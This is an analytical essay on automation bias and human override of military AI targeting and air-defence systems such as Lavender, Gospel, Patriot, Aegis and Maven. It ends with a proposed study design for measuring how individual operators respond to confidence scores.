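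Fitting settings to each operator can't protect against a change in the system's accuracy, because those settings depend on how accurate the system used to be. A fixed limit can, if someone notices that conditions have changed. But everyone then loses the system's help at once, including people who rely on it and may be least able to manage alone. As with alarms, a stricter threshold also means that the system fails to flag more real threats.

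On present evidence, fixed limits should come first. Fitting the threshold or the advice to broad groups of users within those limits has produced predicted gains of at most half a point. One result about self-rated experts is promising, but it needs repeating with professionals and a system that makes mistakes.

Fitting also creates problems of fairness. If one officer gets a recommendation and a colleague who gets none on the same track makes a mistake, an inquiry would have to decide whether to judge them by the same standard. Fitting can also reflect traits that were never entered into the system. Female radiologists in the hospital study were less likely than men to override the AI, so a system that learned from overrides would tend to advise men and women differently. But fitting could make treatment more equal for the people affected if it brought the decisions of strict and lenient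 judges closer together.

A questionnaire is easy to game. Operators who know that high self-ratings lead to fewer recommendations can rate themselves high to reduce their work, or low so that they can put some of the blame on the system. A skill test would be harder to cheat, but in the abstention experiment, people's actual accuracy did not predict how they responded when the system gave no recommendation. Operators could also game a system that learns from their behaviour, by overriding more often to reduce their workload.

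Even honest operators change how they respond to advice over time. The experts who always got advice seemed to accept it less often within eight decisions, while the hospital radiologists rejected fewer of the AI's reports as the months passed. A system would have to keep re-estimating each person's settings and give old decisions less weight, so it would need more new ones.

Staff rotation may leave too little time for that. If an operator sees 20 recommendations a week whose outcomes later become known, collecting 300 takes 15 weeks, more than half of a six-month posting. Moving between consoles set up for other people could also affect decisions. Hood found that people who rated themselves as non-experts were significantly more likely to accept an AI's recommendations when the format changed each time. This may be why he recommends standardising displays. An inexperienced officer covering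 a colleague's shift might accept more recommendations because the screen looks different.

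## Fielded military systems: who sets the threshold and what is recorded

In a war, a command can choose the confidence score at which the system flags a target before any operator sees a recommendation. It can also decide how much checking the operator must do. If a command sets the threshold at 90% and orders operators to approve every flagged target, all operators who obey will have an override rate of zero, including those who would have chosen a threshold of 95%.

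### Lavender and Gospel

Something like this may have happened in Gaza, where the Israeli military used two decision-support systems in the war that began in October 2023. Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) suggests buildings and other physical objects as possible targets, while Lavender deals with people. Public accounts of how soldiers used them come mostly from anonymous sources or the military itself, and outsiders have no logs to check them against.

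In +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), six Israeli intelligence officers describe the early weeks of the war. Sources told the magazine that Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people the system had selected and judged the system 90% accurate. After this check, about two weeks into the war, the army told officers to treat Lavender's output more or less as an order. A senior officer, whom the magazine calls B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each junior suspect, checking only that the target was a man. A strike still required a separate assessment of the expected harm to civilians.

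This looks like automation bias, but if B.'s account is accurate, he was also following a rule that gave him nothing else to check. A more sceptical officer who followed the same rule would have left the same record. B. said he handled dozens of targets a day, but even 60 would have taken only 20 minutes at that speed, so his own workload doesn't explain such short checks.

B. also said that the threshold changed. On days when too few targets scored above the usual rating, "we attacked at a lower threshold", because superiors were demanding more targets. When the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the system began to mark police officers and civil defence workers too. At its peak, he said, it marked 37,000 people. The military denies that any such kill list existed. But the magazine also obtained a 2023 lecture in which an Israeli intelligence commander said his unit ranked the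 results of a similar system and set the threshold.

The 90% accuracy figure no longer applies once the threshold is lowered. Suppose 10,000 people are above the usual threshold and the system is right about 90% of them. Lowering the threshold adds another 10,000, and the system is right about only 60% of those. Accuracy across the whole list falls to 75%, and an officer who still assumes 90% will greatly overestimate how many of the added names are correct. For the same reason, 10% of 37,000 would not be a reliable estimate of how many people were wrongly marked.

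Individuals could still make a large difference earlier in the process. Another of the magazine's sources said he once responded to a drop in the number of attacks by adding, on his own initiative, about 1,200 people to a system that tracked when targets were at home. A study of final approvals alone would not include a decision like that.

The Israeli military (IDF, 2024) gives a very different account, describing Lavender as a database that cross-references existing intelligence and saying that being listed in it isn't enough to make someone a target. Under its rules, an analyst must examine the evidence independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. In a statement last updated in October 2026, the military calls it completely false that the systems select targets autonomously. That doesn't directly answer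 B., who described a human check, though a very cursory one. The rule requiring independent examination also doesn't show how long analysts took or whether every unit complied.

A Washington Post investigation, republished by the NZ Herald, supports parts of both accounts. It reports that vetting suggestions from Gospel and Lavender could take from three minutes to five hours. But two people said that at the start of the war the military cut the human intelligence required to confirm a Lavender prediction from two pieces to one. Another said that at certain times the only check was that the target was male. One soldier said that poorly trained troops sometimes attacked people without confirming Lavender's prediction. Checks of 20 seconds and of several hours could both have happened, in different units or at different times.

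In a footnote to their cadet paper, Kahn and colleagues cite the Post's investigation and say they think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were likely incorrect. They also think the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted. This fits the evidence well, since sources for both investigations describe the military relaxing its own requirements. The claim about timing is weaker, because the Post's report doesn't dispute the 20-second figure and describes checks that were just as cursory. Short checks are also compatible with the claim about commanders, who could have accepted a certain error rate and decided that 20 seconds was long enough.

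According to the Post's sources, an analyst could open the information behind a prediction, but the reports that reached senior commanders didn't show whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or a person. Commanders who couldn't tell the two apart couldn't act on the preference for human intelligence seen in the Israeli experiments. In one unit, software estimated the share of residents who remained near a building and showed green if it was 25% or less. Anyone who went by the colour alone would have treated 2% and 24% the same.

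### Patriot and Aegis

Air defence makes it easier to separate the institution from the person, because two American services run similar systems under different rules. The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis both track aircraft and missiles by radar and guide interceptors towards them. Both can leave identification and firing to people, identify threats and leave people to fire, or do everything automatically unless someone intervenes. In their 2024 report for CSET, Kahn and colleagues compare how the services used them:

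| | Army (Patriot) | Navy (Aegis) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Official practice | Automatic engagement was the default in 2002 guidance | Several qualified sailors help to identify each track |
| Training | Critics said it relied on rote drills | A 1991 manual warned that identification equipment could fail |
| Disaster | Shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, killing three people | Shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing nearly 300 |
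| Mistake | Trusting a wrong identification | Acting against a correct one |

In some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in its semi-automatic mode, and a person who could have overridden the system instead confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified track. Kahn and colleagues attribute the failure to override to the Army's guidance, its training and Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War, which together led crews to react quickly and trust the system. CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, describes the causes as a complex mix of human and machine failures.

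Friendly aircraft also far outnumbered the missiles that crews had to detect. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot might have countered in the first 30 days of the war, and 41,000 aircraft sorties. If the system had recognised all nine attacks but mistaken one sortie in a thousand for a missile, it would have given 41 false warnings and nine correct ones, so only 18% of its warnings would have been right. Many sorties never came near a battery, so this isn't an estimate of Patriot's accuracy. But a crew that had drilled mostly on scenarios with real attacks would have expected nearly every warning to be right.

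Scepticism alone might not have helped the operators of the battery that shot down a British Tornado. Their communications suite was still in transit, so they had fewer ways to check what they saw.

The Navy's disaster was the opposite kind of mistake. The Aegis system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified an aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported it as military and descending. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship the year before.

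In the cadet paper, Kahn and colleagues say the crew rejected the system's output. The CSET report says more cautiously that the crew did not seem to recognise the information. An operator who misreads a display has not decided to override it, and teaching that person to trust the system more wouldn't correct the misreading. Investigators can't distinguish between these explanations from an override rate alone, so they need to know what the operator thought the system was showing.

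Distrust of equipment can also make crews more ready to fire. The Navy's 1991 manual required sailors to assume a contact was an enemy if they got no correct identification response and time was short. Under such a rule, a crew that doubts its equipment has to treat an airliner that doesn't respond as hostile. The manual came after the Vincennes shootdown, so it can't explain that incident.

*Machine Failing* (2024) instead attributes both disasters to flaws in how the military buys and develops software. It also covers the 2017 collision of the USS McCain, which the Navy initially blamed on the crew. Later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software. Comparing operators won't reveal a fault in software that misleads all of them, and retraining whoever was on duty won't fix it.

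Sometimes a service is right to rule out overrides. Lauren Kahn, the lead researcher on the CSET report, explains in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (2025) that F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because correcting the computer makes a crash more likely.

These cases are good evidence that default settings, training and missing equipment can shape a crew's response, but poor evidence of how much operators differ. A handful of accidents can't show how often Army and Navy crews accepted or overrode their systems, and Kahn and colleagues give no such rates for either service. Nobody replayed the same tracks to other crews to see how many would have fired.

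### Maven in the Iran war

The Maven Smart System is the main American example of a modern targeting system. It combines satellite images, drone footage and other intelligence, helps identify targets and presents commanders with options for striking them. According to Kahn and colleagues, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it before 2026 to match, with 20 people, a targeting cell that had needed over 2,000 during the Iraq war. US Central Command reportedly used it extensively in the war against Iran that began in February 2026.

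The published figures are mostly about speed. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that the joint American and Israeli campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours with Maven's help, and 13,000 within a month. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) cites an estimate that American strikes settled at 300 to 500 targets a day. It also reports that the Pentagon and Palantir, Maven's main contractor, declined to comment on how well the system had performed.

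None of these accounts reports how many recommendations operators accepted or overrode, or what confidence scores they saw. NDTV's *'Let AI Do It'* reports that Maven produced more than 1,000 strike options on the first day. Dividing the 1,000 targets hit by that number gives an acceptance rate near 100%, which could easily mislead because the targets hit include Israel's, planners may have chosen many of them before the war, and several options may have concerned the same target.

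The pace also doesn't show how carefully anyone checked the targets. Thirteen thousand targets in a month is about 430 a day. Twenty reviewers working 12-hour shifts would have about 33 minutes for each target, while five would have about eight. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems largely worked as programmed but that people may be unable to keep up. That may be true, but testing it would require knowing how many reviewers there were and how long each decision took.

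Evidence about outcomes doesn't show how operators respond to a system's recommendations. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that civilian harm increased when the United States introduced early military AI in Somalia, and finds no evidence that the technology reduced it. But more strikes, looser rules or worse intelligence could have increased the harm regardless of how operators treated the system's output. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation. To find out which analysts do, a military would need to compare how often each one overrides right and wrong recommendations.

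### What states have agreed to do

Nearly 60 countries had endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy by October 2024. It includes a provision, which Kahn and colleagues quote, that states should train people who use military AI or approve its use, so that they understand its limits and can mitigate the risk of automation bias. In May 2025, a provisional text from a UN group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons went slightly further, calling for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate" automation bias as far as possible.

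Neither passage requires states to measure individual operators. A state could follow the Declaration's provision by giving everyone the same course. Detecting automation bias does require some measurement, but a state could measure only a unit's average. If 18 of a unit's 20 operators accept 10% of wrong recommendations and the other two accept all of them, the unit's average is 19%. A course that stops the 18 from accepting any, but has no effect on the other two, lowers the average to 10%. The course looks like a success even though two operators still accept every wrong recommendation.

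Both passages also mention only automation bias. A military could reduce this bias by encouraging operators to override recommendations more often, but they would then reject more correct ones too.

Kahn argues that militaries could become better than companies at managing these risks, because they control their users' training and test their systems in high-pressure conditions. The Army has not yet used that advantage fully. Michael Hay, an Army research psychologist writing for the Modern War Institute, says the full extent of automation bias in units under combat stress is still unknown. He wants experiments at the Army's combat training centres that vary fatigue, stress and tempo, and that compare ways of presenting the AI's output, such as confidence scores, ranked lists and colour codes.

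### A study a military could run

Hay's proposal could be extended to measure individual operators. For each recommendation, the system would record:

| Record | Reason for keeping it |
| --- | --- |
| Operator, identified by a code | Links one person's decisions |
| Displayed confidence and current system threshold | Separates the operator's response from the command's settings |
| First judgement, before the advice appears | Distinguishes switching from agreement |
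| Final decision and who made it | Shows where in the chain an override occurred |
| Time taken | Shows whether the operator had time to check |
| Later-verified outcome | Shows whether accepting or overriding was correct |

In a simulator, every operator could judge the same 200 cases, replayed from exercises in which the organisers knew what every aircraft or vehicle was. Logs from live operations would not be enough, because operators on different shifts see different cases. Researchers would include known errors at rates that match the displayed scores. With 50 cases each at 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, the system would be wrong in 20, 15, 10 and 5 of them. The scores would then be calibrated, so operators would be right to trust them. In the West Point and Australian experiments, by contrast, about half the advice was wrong.

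Researchers should randomize the order of cases so that fatigue doesn't always affect the same ones. Asking people for a first judgement may make them reluctant to abandon it, so researchers could omit that question on a random quarter of cases and check whether acceptance of the AI's recommendation changes. They could also impose a 20-second limit on half the cases to find out whose decisions depend most on having time.

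Operators should do some cases alone and some with their usual crew. Hay describes NASA experiments in which flight crews using electronic checklists with automated cues talked less before deciding than crews using paper ones, and followed wrong cues more often. A person who questions the system when working alone might therefore stay quiet in a group.

The analysis would extend the earlier logistic model:

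log-odds of accepting = operator's intercept + operator's slope × score + case effect + effect of first judgement

The case effect captures anything about a case that makes all operators more or less likely to accept the recommendation. The last term accounts for whether the operator's first judgement already agreed with the system's recommendation.

Here is how much 20 or 200 cases would reveal about an invented operator who accepts half of recommendations at 80% confidence and has a slope of one for every ten points. The cases are spread evenly over the four scores, and the ranges extend two standard errors either side of the true value:

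| Quantity | True value | Range with 20 cases | Range with 200 cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operator threshold | 80% | 69% to 91% | 77% to 83% |
| Slope | 1 | 0 to 2 | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 30% | 0% to 67% | 18% to 42% |

After 20 cases, a researcher couldn't rule out that this operator ignores the score. After 200, the response to the score is clear, but the rate of accepting wrong recommendations is still fairly uncertain because only 50 of the recommendations were wrong. These ranges assume that only the score affects the decision. Cases where the operator already agreed with the system would reveal less, so the real ranges would be somewhat wider.

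Two hundred cases at two minutes each would take just under seven hours, which a unit could spread over four sessions. Comparing the same operator with and without a time limit would leave 100 cases in each condition and make each range about 1.4 times as wide. A hierarchical model would recover some of the lost precision.

The researchers should then check whether thresholds from the simulator predict overrides in live operations. If the thresholds don't, the test may still be useful for comparing displays, but a commander shouldn't use it to decide who stands watch.

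### Secrecy, missing outcomes and discipline

A military would have good reasons to keep the detailed results secret. An enemy who learned that most crews accept a label at 90% confidence would know how convincing a decoy had to be. But a military could publish how much operators differed, and whether their overrides improved accuracy, without naming the system or revealing its settings. Researchers with security clearance but outside the chain of command could check the analysis. At present, the public sometimes learns even basic facts only from people who take legal risks to speak. The soldier who told the Post about Israeli practice did so anonymously because describing military technology without government approval is a crime in Israel.

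Missing outcomes are harder to deal with. When an officer rejects a target, nobody may learn whether it was a real one. The bail study had a similar gap, but its researchers knew what released defendants did. After an air strike, investigators may be unable to establish who the dead were, so outcomes may be missing for accepted recommendations too.

Suppose investigators can verify 40 of 100 strikes and find that 36 hit the right target. Accuracy among the verified strikes is 90%, but accuracy for all 100 could be from 36% to 96%. Verification can also miss errors that the checkers share with the system. The 90% figure for Lavender came from intelligence staff checking its selections by hand, so a wrong selection would have counted as correct if the same false information misled both the staff and the system.

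Air defence is therefore a better place to start than strikes on people, because investigators can establish what an aircraft was after an exercise, and often after a real engagement. For strikes, researchers could rely on replayed cases with known answers. They could use live logs mainly to study how long operators took and whether they accepted the recommendation, without claiming to know which decisions were right.

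Commanders may also want to use override scores to discipline people. Hay points out that a commander who follows their own judgement and is wrong may look reckless, while one who follows the AI can claim to have used the best tool available. Putting a personal override score in a promotion file would add to the pressure to follow the AI. If commanders instead punished operators for accepting too many recommendations, operators would override a few for show. Either way, the log would stop measuring operators' judgement.

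The safest arrangement is to keep the research logs out of personnel files, give operators their own results privately, and give commanders only results for the unit. An inquiry into a fatal mistake would still need the record of that decision, including the threshold and checking rules in force at the time and who set them.
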